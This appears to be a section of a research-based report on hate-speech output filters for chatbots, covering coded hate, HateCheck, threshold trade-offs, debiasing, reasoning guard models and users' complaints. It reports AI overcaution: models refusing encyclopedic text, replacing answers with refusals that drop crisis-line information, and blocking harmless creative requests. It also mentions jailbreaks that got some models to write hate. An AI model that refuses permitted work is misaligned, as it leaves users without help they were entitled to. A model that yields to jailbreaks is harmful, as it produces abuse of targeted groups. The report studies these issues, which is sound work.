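This task differs from filtering, because a report describing an attack on a synagogue isn't hate speech and a filter should let it through. The task does test whether a model can interpret an antisemitic symbol. OpenAI and Meta have since released much stronger models, so the scores probably understate the ability of the best current models. However, output filters often run on small models to save time and money, and the Llama model that handled the definitions badly was small.

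Researchers have paid less attention to implicit hate than to open abuse. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, of which 30.4 percent fully addressed implicit hate. Only six combined a language model with a structured source of knowledge, which could let developers add a new coded expression without retraining the model.

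### When a chatbot would write such text

Most of this evidence comes from human posts or from texts that researchers commissioned as tests. Current chatbots are unlikely to write hate in answer to ordinary questions, and many refuse direct requests for it. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for text about 34 identity groups, and half of the requests invited negative text. They also repeated each request inside jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the open model GPT-OSS produced no hateful text with or without a jailbreak. Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced it in 1,253 of 1,836 responses. The risk therefore depends a good deal on which model a developer chooses.

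GPT-5-mini labelled almost all of these responses, and a model could miss subtle hate. But the researchers checked 100 responses each from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS by hand and agreed with every label.

They also tested hate-speech classifiers on an older collection of machine-written text that people had labelled. OpenAI's current moderation model had an F1 of 0.94 on text by GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on text by GPT-4. Much of this gap comes from the mix of texts rather than from filters struggling with more capable writers. About 72 percent of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30 percent of the GPT-4 texts, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.84 on the first set and 0.46 on the second. The requests also named the groups openly, so the test doesn't measure how well classifiers detect coded hate.

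Coded hate is more likely to appear when a user's request supplies the material or the point of view. If a user asks a chatbot to continue an essay about the "cosmopolitan elite", the model tends to keep the essay's vocabulary, whether or not the user means it as a code. A novelist may ask for a speech by an extremist character, and a student may ask for a summary of a white-supremacist pamphlet. An accurate summary could repeat the pamphlet's codes without explaining them. A word-based filter may find nothing to flag in any of these outputs. Blocking them would sometimes be wrong, because the student, for example, needs to know the pamphlet's claims.

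The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has measured two of these situations. For *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, using requests meant to resemble those of ordinary users. On average, the models did worst at summarising documents. Some set out arguments that Jews control the financial system without countering them or indicating that the theory is harmful. Some also wrote video scripts in which a persona blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for economic collapses. Anthropic's Claude scored highest overall, with 80 out of 100.

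These examples name Jews openly, so they are at most implicit hate, not coded hate. ADL scored how well the models recognised and countered hateful ideas. This is a stricter standard than not producing hate, since a neutral summary with no warning can fail. Its index also covers hostility to Zionism, and people disagree about when that is antisemitic. For this reason, Halevy and colleagues left out reports labelled only as anti-Israel.

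The evidence on coded extremism in chatbot output is thin compared with the evidence on human posts. ADL recorded what the models wrote but didn't run the answers through an output filter. Mendelsohn, de Kock and their colleagues tested whether models recognise codes but didn't measure how often models repeat them in a summary or a story. To test the filter directly, researchers would have chatbots summarise and continue documents that contain known codes, ask people who know the codes to label the results, and measure the filter's miss rate. They would also need documents that use the same words innocently, to measure how many harmless answers the filter would block.

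## Whether a new threshold or a repaired classifier removes both errors

Moving a filter's threshold reduces one error but increases the other, because classifiers score many harmless texts above many hateful ones. Suppose a filter gives 0.7 to "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" and 0.4 to "Immigrants belong in a zoo". A threshold below 0.4 blocks both sentences, and one above 0.7 blocks neither. Any threshold in between makes both errors, blocking the rebuttal and allowing the insult.

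A classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC is 0.87, the harmless text outranks the hateful one in about 13 percent of pairs, and no threshold gets both texts in those pairs right. A useful repair therefore has to change the order of the scores, because lowering them all without reordering them has the same effect as raising the threshold.

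### HateCheck

Both sentences above come from templates in HateCheck, a set of test cases designed to expose this problem. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the cases by reviewing published error analyses and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

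HateCheck has 29 tests with 3,728 cases averaging about nine words each. Eighteen tests contain hate, such as threats, slurs and implicit insults. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles it, including counter-speech, friendly profanity and negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die"). Five trained annotators labelled every case, and a case stayed in only if at least four of them agreed with the intended label.

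The team's results for two commercial services show that a classifier can make few errors of one kind because it makes many of the other. Perspective recognised 85.0 percent of the implicit insults as hateful, but it correctly passed only 15.6 percent of the counter-speech that quoted hate. SiftNinja, a service from the moderation company Two Hat, passed 79.8 percent of that counter-speech but caught none of the implicit insults. It passed so much counter-speech because it flagged very little of anything, and it missed 92.1 percent of open statements such as "I hate [group]".

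### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck to measure both errors in current open systems. For ten more languages they used *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which has broadly matching tests but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. They tested the systems on 882 to 973 harmless look-alikes and 138 to 145 examples of implicit hate in each language, though in most languages they ran the slower guard models on only a sample of the look-alikes.

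The five systems were a list of offensive words, an open toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard model trained on all eleven languages. The table gives the results for English and the two languages in which the larger guard models did worst. Each pair of percentages gives the share of harmless look-alikes flagged, then the share of implicit hate missed.

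| System | English | English AUC | Arabic | Arabic AUC | Romanised Hindi | Hindi AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 0.43 | 4.3 / 100 | 0.48 | 0 / 100 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 0.52 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 0.56 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3 / 15.0 | 0.73 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 0.55 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2 / 8.6 | 0.84 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 0.59 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 0.54 |
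| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 0.87 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 0.59 | 56.7 / 40.0 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaker annotators | – | 0.99 | – | 0.86 | – | 0.92 |

Annotators give labels, not scores, so their figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that they label correctly. For a yes-or-no decision, balanced accuracy equals AUC. The word list's figure is also balanced accuracy.

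In English, PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate but flagged 60.7 percent of the harmless cases. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 8.6 percent of the implicit hate and flagged 26.2 percent of the harmless cases. Their AUCs are close, at 0.87 and 0.84, so most of the difference between their error rates comes from how readily each model flags text. Switching models would therefore mostly exchange one error for the other. A developer can make the same exchange within one model. If the developer also blocks text that the small Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", the share of harmless English cases flagged rises from 41.3 percent to at least 78 percent.

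In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than individual native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators had labelled 55 percent of the harmless look-alikes as hateful, so the models had a low standard to meet. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, a borderline case.

Larger models helped in nine of the languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the 8B version and PolyGuard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), the AUC hardly changed. The table also shows that false positive rates can mislead when published alone. The word list had a false positive rate of zero on the romanised Hindi cases because its Hindi entries are in a different script and matched nothing.

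These figures don't estimate how often an output filter would make each error. Sabadin and colleagues entered each case as a user's prompt, and developers built the guard models to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech, so a guard model might flag a harmless case for a reason unrelated to hate. The look-alikes are also much harder to classify than most chatbot answers. But HateCheck has been public for years, so some systems may have been trained on its cases, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

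Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that builds systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston, the third author, advises it. All three have a stake in the argument that existing moderation relies too much on vocabulary. But they tested none of the company's products, and they published the output for every case, so others can check the results.

### Why the gap between languages looks too large

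One natural summary of such a test is the error rate in the worst-served language minus the rate in the best-served one. Chance inflates this figure. Suppose a system's true error rate is 10 percent in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests it on 100 cases per language. The measured rates will typically differ from the true rate by about three percentage points, and the subtraction uses only the highest and lowest of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the researcher should expect a gap of 9.2 points even though the true rates are equal.

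The larger guard models' false positive rates varied across languages no more than expected by chance, but their miss rates varied more. For the 8B Qwen3Guard, the miss rate was 68.6 points higher in romanised Hindi than in English, and chance would account for only about 23.5 points of that gap.

### Correcting the labels

If a new threshold can't fix how the classifier ranks outputs, a developer has to repair the classifier. No repair tested so far removes both errors, though several reduce one of them.

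One option is to correct the classifier's training labels. Sap and colleagues had found that labellers call fewer AAE tweets offensive when they know the likely dialect. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) built an automatic relabelling method on this finding and tested it on the Founta tweets. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" If a classifier then labelled the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless.

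The researchers changed 954 of 8,260 labels this way. A classifier trained on the corrected data wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), down from 16.8 percent. Some of this drop may have come from the classifier becoming more lenient overall, since the method only changed labels from toxic to harmless. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84 percent, so roughly one change in six may have been a mistake. They warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE and might add toxic language. They suggest hiring AAE speakers or experts to label the data instead.

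Community annotators disagree with each other, as Chance and colleagues' raters did about reclaimed slurs. Some raters will consider any single label for a post containing one wrong. Community labels are still better than those of crowdworkers who don't know the dialect, but they can't bring the measured error rates close to zero.

### Balancing and debiasing the data

Another repair keeps the existing labels and adds harmless text about the affected groups to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the Jigsaw team checked how well this had worked by comparing Perspective's first toxicity classifier with its sixth, for which Jigsaw had added such text.

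On template sentences, the first version scored a random toxic sentence about other groups above a random harmless sentence containing "homosexual" only 43 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The sixth version did so 91 percent of the time. For "gay", the figure rose from 57 to 84 percent.

Jigsaw also tested both versions on 1.8 million real comments, including 450,000 that raters had labelled by the groups mentioned. On comments under 100 characters, the balanced version did better for most groups. On comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Jigsaw had added most of its extra text among short comments, where the imbalance was worst, and results did not improve for groups for which it had added nothing, such as Black and Asian people. Balancing therefore seems to work mainly for the groups and kinds of text that a developer thinks to include. This seriously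 limits its use for chatbots, whose answers are usually much longer than 100 characters.

Developers still balance training data in this way, and Jigsaw's long work on the method may help explain Perspective's near parity between groups in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues. Stepanov and Smechov trained their Opir guard models on harmless examples that mention sensitive subjects, including counter-speech, and 24 of their 854 detailed labels are for safe text. Kim and colleagues used another form of balancing when they added dialect prompts to a filter's training data.

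Debiasing methods try, without adding any data, to stop a classifier from relying on certain words. One method that Zhou and colleagues tested trains two classifiers together. The first receives only suspect features, such as swear words, and learns to predict what it can from them. The second receives the full text and is trained to rely on everything else. After training, the developer uses only the second classifier.

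When the suspect features were swear words, the false positive rate on tweets containing them fell from 64.7 to 43.7 percent. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent, and the false positive rate on tweets that named a minority group rose from 10.2 to 14.0 percent. The classifier may have relied more on group names as it relied less on swear words.

Another method discards the training examples that a classifier classifies easily, because it can get those right with a crude shortcut. The table compares this method, the two-classifier method applied to dialect, and relabelling. The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets by users who had stated their race.

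| Training method | F1 | AAE false positive rate | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Two classifiers, dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling lowered the false positive rate on AAE the most, but it also slightly lowered F1. Training on the hardest third of the data lowered the false positive rate almost as much, but the classifier then flagged Black authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, up from 1.74 times. Fewer false positives on AAE therefore did not lead to more equal treatment of the people who write it. The comparison between Black and white authors assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often, and the F1 scores were computed from test labels that have the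 same bias as the training data.

The main objection to debiasing, raised in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024), is that it also discards useful evidence. Slurs often signal hate, so a classifier trained to ignore them will miss some hate speech. The drop in accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured for swear words fits this objection, although their method of keeping only the hardest examples avoided that drop.

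### A separate threshold for each group

A developer can also leave the classifier as it is and apply a different threshold to each group. Success depends on whether the scores are shifted or overlapping, a distinction that Borkan and colleagues draw.

Suppose a classifier scores harmless texts about gay people between 0.5 and 0.6, and hateful ones between 0.8 and 0.9. It scores all other texts 0.4 lower, so harmless ones fall between 0.1 and 0.2 and hateful ones between 0.4 and 0.5. No single threshold suits both groups. For example, 0.3 blocks every text about gay people, and 0.7 lets through every hateful text in the other group. But a threshold of 0.7 for texts about gay people and 0.3 for the rest would make no errors, because the classifier still scores hateful texts above harmless ones within each group.

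Separate thresholds can't remove both errors if the scores of harmless and toxic comments overlap within a group. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective's first version mostly shifted the scores of template sentences, but on real short comments about gay people, the scores of harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost completely. Raising the threshold to spare the harmless comments would also have let through abuse of gay people. For this reason, Sabadin and colleagues advise developers to treat a fix for false positives in one community as unfinished until they have measured how well the filter still protects that community.

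The paper's own results show the same limit across languages. The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless look-alike was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 would pass the typical look-alike in French and flag it in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language would mostly replace one type of error with the other, because the classifier's AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

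Group thresholds also require the filter to know the group. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes systems with a separate threshold for each gender and lists group labels as a requirement of the method. Text rarely comes with such labels. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) had no information about who wrote its texts, so it grouped them by whether they mentioned religion, race or gender, which an output filter could also do. A threshold for AAE would need a dialect detector, which would make errors of its own, and anyone could get hateful text past the filter by asking for it in the dialect with the more lenient threshold.

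Letting readers choose their own thresholds avoids these problems. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) fitted Perspective's threshold to each participant's ratings, which improved accuracy for 71.5 percent of participants. Fitting thresholds to whole demographic groups helped less, which suggests that people in the same group want different things. But a personal threshold only lets a reader choose between the two errors. It can't help someone who wants to read counter-speech without seeing abuse that gets the same score.

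### Written policies

Guard models are another possible repair because a developer can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. A policy can make distinctions that a toxicity score does not capture. For example, *To Jev or Not?* (2026) instructs a model to count offensive text as non-hate unless it meets the written definition of hate.

The best evidence for run-time policies comes from Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter guard model on about 10,000 public examples, then tested it on WildGuardTest, which they had kept out of the training data. The guard's F1 rose from 0.772 with its standard policy to 0.823 when they gave it the test set's own list of harm categories.

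Part of that gain again came from trading one error for another. On prompts disguised to evade a filter, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the new policy caught about four more harmful prompts in every 100 but wrongly flagged about three more harmless ones. On undisguised prompts, the increase in harmful prompts caught was about the same, and almost no additional harmless ones were flagged. A well-matched policy can therefore produce a real improvement, at least on easy cases. These results cover all kinds of harm, so they don't show what a better definition of hate would achieve.

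A policy also helps only if the developer knows what to write, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and the model applies it as intended. When Chance and Chang amended ShieldGemma's policy to permit reclaimed slurs, the model's scores for derogatory uses fell too.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This should help with implicit hate, where the classifier has to infer what the text leaves unstated. It might also help a model detect when a sentence quotes an insult in order to reject it.

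The evidence on whether reasoning improves accuracy is mixed. When Zheng and colleagues removed the reasoning step from their guard, F1 fell on five of six test sets, including all three that contain chatbot responses. On BeaverTails, one of those three, it fell from 0.832 to 0.720. But *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found no benefit in a similar comparison. Na trained the same small Llama model twice on 127,465 examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

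The difference may come from the training. Na's model learned to imitate another system's reasoning, while Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewarded their guard when its reasoning led to the correct verdict. In guards trained by imitation, the reasoning may have little influence on the verdict. When Na had a guard generate its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5 percent of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 2.5 percent for a different guard judging text. These models seem to reach a verdict before they generate the reasoning for it.

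A more serious objection concerns false positives, which a useful filter must keep to a very low rate because hate is rare in chatbot answers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe prompts and responses, then set its threshold to flag at most 1 percent of safe texts. It caught 40.0 percent of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8 percent with it, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

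Reasoning has this effect because it pushes scores towards 0 or 1. In one example, a model first gave a safe prompt a 9 percent chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99 percent by the end of its reasoning. If many safe and unsafe texts all score about 0.99, a threshold high enough to pass the safe ones will also pass most of the unsafe ones. Na found a similar difference between two separate models. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8 percent of harmful texts, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1 percent.

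Chegini and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the two modes. Averaging matched or beat the better mode on every test set they tried, but those tests covered made-up claims in chatbot answers, not unsafe text. They also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90 percent certain. On ToxicChat, this instruction raised the share of unsafe prompts that one reasoning model caught from 21.5 to 40.1 percent at the same false positive rate, though reasoning still did worse overall than a direct verdict.

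None of these studies reports separate results for implicit hate, reclaimed slurs or dialect. Na suspects that current test sets may be too easy for reasoning to improve results, and expects it to help more with policies that require several steps. Patel and colleagues' results with guided reasoning about antisemitism support this. Reasoning may therefore help with the cases that word-based classifiers miss. A developer would still have to check how many harmless answers it blocks, and run it on every answer, using what Na estimates is about 100 times the computation of a small classifier.

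### More of the conversation

Whichever of the above repairs is used, a classifier that reads only the text it is scoring must give identical texts the same score. If one is harmful and the other is not, it will get at least one of them wrong. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old by an unknown adult or by an older sibling planning a surprise present. In a chatbot's output, "They should all go back where they came from" may be a villain's line in a story the user requested or the chatbot's own answer to a question about refugees, and only the rest of the conversation can show which.

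Guard models can already read the user's request along with the answer, so this repair needs no new technology. There is little evidence on how much it helps, because the standard tests measure it poorly. HateCheck excludes cases that depend on context by design. Na found that a classifier limited to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, matched a reasoning guard on common safety test sets, most of which contain short texts or put the decisive passage near the beginning. A filter that used a long conversation well would score almost no better on such tests.

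Sabadin and colleagues point out that using more context also means analyzing more ordinary private speech. This objection is strongest for private messages between people. A chatbot's provider already processes the whole conversation, so the filter adds little exposure unless the developer sends the text to an outside moderation service. For chatbots, the larger problem may be that users write much of the context themselves. A filter that permits a villain's hateful speech because the user asked for a story will also permit it when the user asked for the story only to get the speech.

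## What filtering does to the text users receive

A false positive rate describes one text at a time, but users send many messages and products serve many users. The text users receive also depends on how often the model writes hate speech, how the product handles a flagged draft, and how often the same person encounters the filter. The three examples below show these effects with illustrative numbers.

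### When hate is rare

When hate is rare, most of a filter's blocks can be wrong, even if the filter is more accurate than the one in the earlier example. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 answers are hateful, and that the filter catches 90 percent of the hateful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate is lower than the 3 to 8 percent that Proebsting and colleagues measured on film plots and similar texts. The filter still blocks 999 harmless answers and 90 hateful ones, so only about 8 percent of its blocks are correct.

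In general, if a share h of the answers is hateful, and the filter catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of blocks that are correct = hr ÷ (hr + (1 − h)f)

The table applies the same filter to three models, from worst behaved to best.

| Hateful answers per 100,000 | Hateful answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
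| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The fewer hateful answers the model produces, the smaller the share of blocks that are correct, because the filter stops far less hate while the number of wrong blocks hardly changes. With 100 hateful answers, the filter blocks about 11 harmless answers for each hateful one it blocks, a ratio that the developer of a children's app might accept. With 10, it blocks about 111. For half the blocks to be correct in the middle row (100 hateful answers), the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

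*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the model answers flagged by two filters had been labelled harmless. The team, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, had annotators write 1,250 prompts about hate, sex, violence and self-harm, about half of them harmful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 answered with no filter attached, and people labelled 46 of the answers harmful. Azure's filter, set to block medium severity and above, flagged 120 answers, of which 16 (about 13 percent) were harmful. Some of the errors may have been close calls, because the team counted 95 low-severity answers as harmless. In a second test, with GPT-5 and a different filter, about 17 percent of the flagged answers were harmful, according to labels from a language model.

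In the first test, the filter blocked 104 harmless answers, and the published counts imply that at least 78 of them were replies to harmful prompts. One prompt claimed that Hindus are less successful than other people because they are not intelligent. The filter flagged the model's reply, which said that this was a stereotype with no scientific basis and explained what does cause differences between groups.

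Screening the prompts as well would have reduced the harmful answers shown from 30 to 12. But it would also have raised the share of conversations blocked from 9.6 to 52.1 percent, even though the models had given harmful answers to only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts.

Ordinary traffic produces far fewer blocks. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs to a product and found that an output filter alone would block 0.11 percent of the answers. So the false positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.11 percent, far below the 1 percent in the worked example. About four fifths of the blocks followed a harmless prompt, according to automatic labels that the team couldn't check because of privacy rules.

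### When the product replaces an answer

A product can also have a second model rewrite a flagged answer, then run the filter again. When Hu and colleagues tried this on the 120 flagged answers, three remained blocked, and human reviewers judged the other 117 rewrites safe and relevant.

However, the replacements often contained less than the originals. In 37 of the 109 examples the team reviewed, the second model had rewritten the answer, cutting the average length from 382 to 248 words. In the other 72, it had replaced an answer averaging 326 words with a refusal averaging 61. The user who made the claim about Hindus would have received a notice that the request violated a policy on stereotypes and a suggestion to look at evidence on education and economic opportunity, without the original explanation of why the claim is false.

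In another example, a user asked about fetish dating apps. The rewritten answer kept the safety advice but named no apps and referred to "alternative lifestyles". Some answers related to self-harm lost their crisis-line information. A developer who counts only blocked answers would miss these losses.

### Which drafts get through

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of a chatbot's drafts are in African American English (AAE), that every draft is harmless, and that the filter wrongly flags 20 percent of the AAE drafts and 5 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 drafts, 80 of the 100 in AAE pass, and so do 855 of the other 900. Filtering therefore lowers the AAE share of what users receive from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent (80 of 935).

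A fall from 10 to 8.6 percent would be hard to notice across the product's whole output, but a novelist who wants dialogue in AAE would notice the filtering much more easily, because it removes one draft in five.

Regeneration makes the loss harder to see. If the product replaces each flagged draft with a new one from the same mix until a draft passes, the AAE share is still 8.6 percent, but nobody sees an error message. Some users who would have received AAE receive standard English instead.

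A product may instead generate several drafts and show the one with the lowest hate-speech score. The filter can then change the mix of dialects users see even if no draft would have scored high enough to be blocked. In an extreme case, 10 percent of drafts are in African American English (AAE) and every AAE draft scores higher than every other draft. A product that picks the lowest-scoring of four drafts would then show AAE only when all four were in AAE, or once in 10,000 answers. Real scores overlap, so the actual effect would be much smaller.

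### Ten messages in a row

Suppose two people each ask a chatbot to polish ten harmless messages, one writing in AAE and the other in standard English. At the same error rates of 20 and 5 percent, the filter would wrongly block an average of two messages for the AAE writer and 0.5 for the standard English writer. If the errors are independent, the AAE writer has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of having no messages wrongly blocked, compared with about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) for the standard English writer.

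Real errors aren't independent, because people tend to return to the same words and subjects. At the other extreme, the filter might wrongly block either all of a person's messages or none. Then 80 percent of AAE writers and 95 percent of the others would have no messages wrongly blocked. That is more people than if errors were independent, but one AAE writer in five would be unable to use the tool at all. The average number of wrong blocks is the same in both cases, so it can't show how the errors are spread among users.

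### Why loss can hide a biased filter

Researchers sometimes look for this kind of harm by measuring a language model's loss, which is how badly it predicts a text. A model that has become worse at writing AAE should have a higher loss on AAE texts. But *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) proved that an output filter can be heavily biased and still barely change the loss.

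Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes a particular text x, which is n tokens long. The loss per token is −ln p(x) ÷ n. Suppose the filter accepts x with probability c(x), which is never lower than some minimum ε, and the product generates new texts until the filter accepts one. The probability that the user receives x is then

q(x) = p(x) c(x) ÷ Z

Here Z is the average chance of acceptance over everything the model might write, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z is itself at most 1, dividing by it can't make q(x) smaller. And since c(x) is at least ε,

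q(x) ≥ ε p(x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality, and dividing by n gives the loss per token:

−ln q(x) ÷ n ≤ −ln p(x) ÷ n − ln(ε) ÷ n

The filter therefore raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n.

Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. Suppose it lets through one such text in 100 (ε = 0.01) and each text is 100 tokens long. The loss then rises by at most 4.605 ÷ 100, or about 0.046. A tester could easily dismiss that increase, which is about 2 percent of the 2.40 that the team's own model scored on ordinary web text. But if a tenth of the model's drafts mention female actors, such texts fall from 10 percent of what users receive to about 0.1 percent.

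Per-token loss doesn't reveal this because the filter acts once on each text, and the loss averages that effect over all the tokens. For a 1,000-token text, the same filter adds less than 0.005 to the loss. A stricter filter would be hardly easier for a tester to detect. Even if it accepted only one flagged text in 100 million, it could add at most about 0.18 to the loss of a 100-token text. In the earlier AAE example, the filter would increase the gap in loss between AAE and other 100-token texts by only about 0.002.

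The bound doesn't cover a filter that blocks every flagged text, for which ε is zero and the loss on blocked texts is infinite. A tester would notice the infinite loss when measuring the whole product, but not when measuring the model alone, since an output filter doesn't change the model's own loss.

Although a large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, a small one isn't evidence of fairness. The small gaps of 0.09 to 0.13 that Welbl and colleagues found across groups for one output filter therefore don't show that the filter is fair. A more direct test is to count how many harmless texts by or about each group the filter lets through.

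### Telling a block from a refusal

Users can't easily tell whether a filter has blocked an answer or the model has refused to give one. Researchers can separate the two if they have access to both. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) ran Wikipedia text on 421 subjects through OpenAI's moderation service and separately asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it. The models' refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. Because the text is encyclopedic, most of these refusals were probably unnecessary.

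The refusals also changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. A user could not have known that the change was in the model's behaviour rather than in a filter.

Researchers can badly underrate a model if they count filter blocks as wrong answers. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark whose questions are hidden in stories, counts blocks separately. Anthropic's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to put these questions to Claude Fable 5.1, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would have given it a score near zero. This filter acted on prompts, and the benchmark doesn't test for hate speech, but the same mistake is possible with output filters.

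Models can also moderate content without refusing to answer. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined model responses about books that people have tried to remove from libraries, often over sexual content, LGBTQ themes or race. The models mostly gave warnings and hedged recommendations rather than refusals. A study that counts such warnings as moderation will therefore report much more of it than one that counts only blocked answers.

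### Complaints about moderation on Reddit

The broadest account of users' experiences is *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented at the USENIX Security conference. They read the policies of 14 text and image generators, then analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about moderation in creative work. The posts, dating up to October 2024, covered six products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney.

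Users described the six products as generally good at stopping malicious requests, including requests for hate speech. But users of five complained that the product blocked harmless requests, and users of all six complained that moderation ignored the purpose of a creative task. They gave examples from horror, historical writing and satire. Many complaints concerned image prompts, such as one for a kitchen scene that Midjourney rejected because of the word "cutting" in "cutting board".

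Most of the posts don't show whether a filter or the model was responsible, but some contain clues. One ChatGPT user reported that finished articles disappeared after the prompt mentioned an adult work on sexuality and gender studies, which suggests a filter removed them. A Claude user writing about a bank robber got a written objection to a detail about kicking puppies, which looks like the model's own refusal. Another ChatGPT user complained that the hero of a fight scene always recovered at once and became a role model. Gao and colleagues attribute problems like the last one to training that steers models towards widely accepted values, not to moderation. Changing a filter's threshold could help only the first of these writers.

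Users often asked the chatbot why it had blocked something, and the answers made little sense. One user realized that "ChatGPT doesn't actually know why the content policy kicked in." A model has no access to a separate filter's reasons unless the product passes them on, so it may invent an explanation from the prompt. Gao and colleagues recommend telling users at which stage the block occurred and which rule they may have broken.

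Wrongly blocked text is also hard to challenge. Only five of the 14 companies clearly described an appeal process short of legal action, and most of those appeals were for suspended accounts, not blocked text. One user waited five months to get an account back. Some people gave up before that point, and people who stop using a tool soon stop appearing in its filter's error counts. A user of ChatGPT's image generator who had become afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings wrote, "It's resulted in me just not using it."

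These posts can't show how common any of the problems are. Gao and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "censor" and "filter", which over-represents people with complaints, and they counted how many products had each problem, not how many users encountered it. The companies have since replaced most of the models involved.

### Web interfaces and APIs

People who use a chatbot's website may get different moderation from developers who use its API, the interface other software uses to call the model. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both their websites and their APIs in October 2025, and concluded that the websites moderated more. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The table shows how often each judge considered one response more moderated than the other.

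| Judge | Gemini, website | Gemini, API | ChatGPT, website | ChatGPT, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

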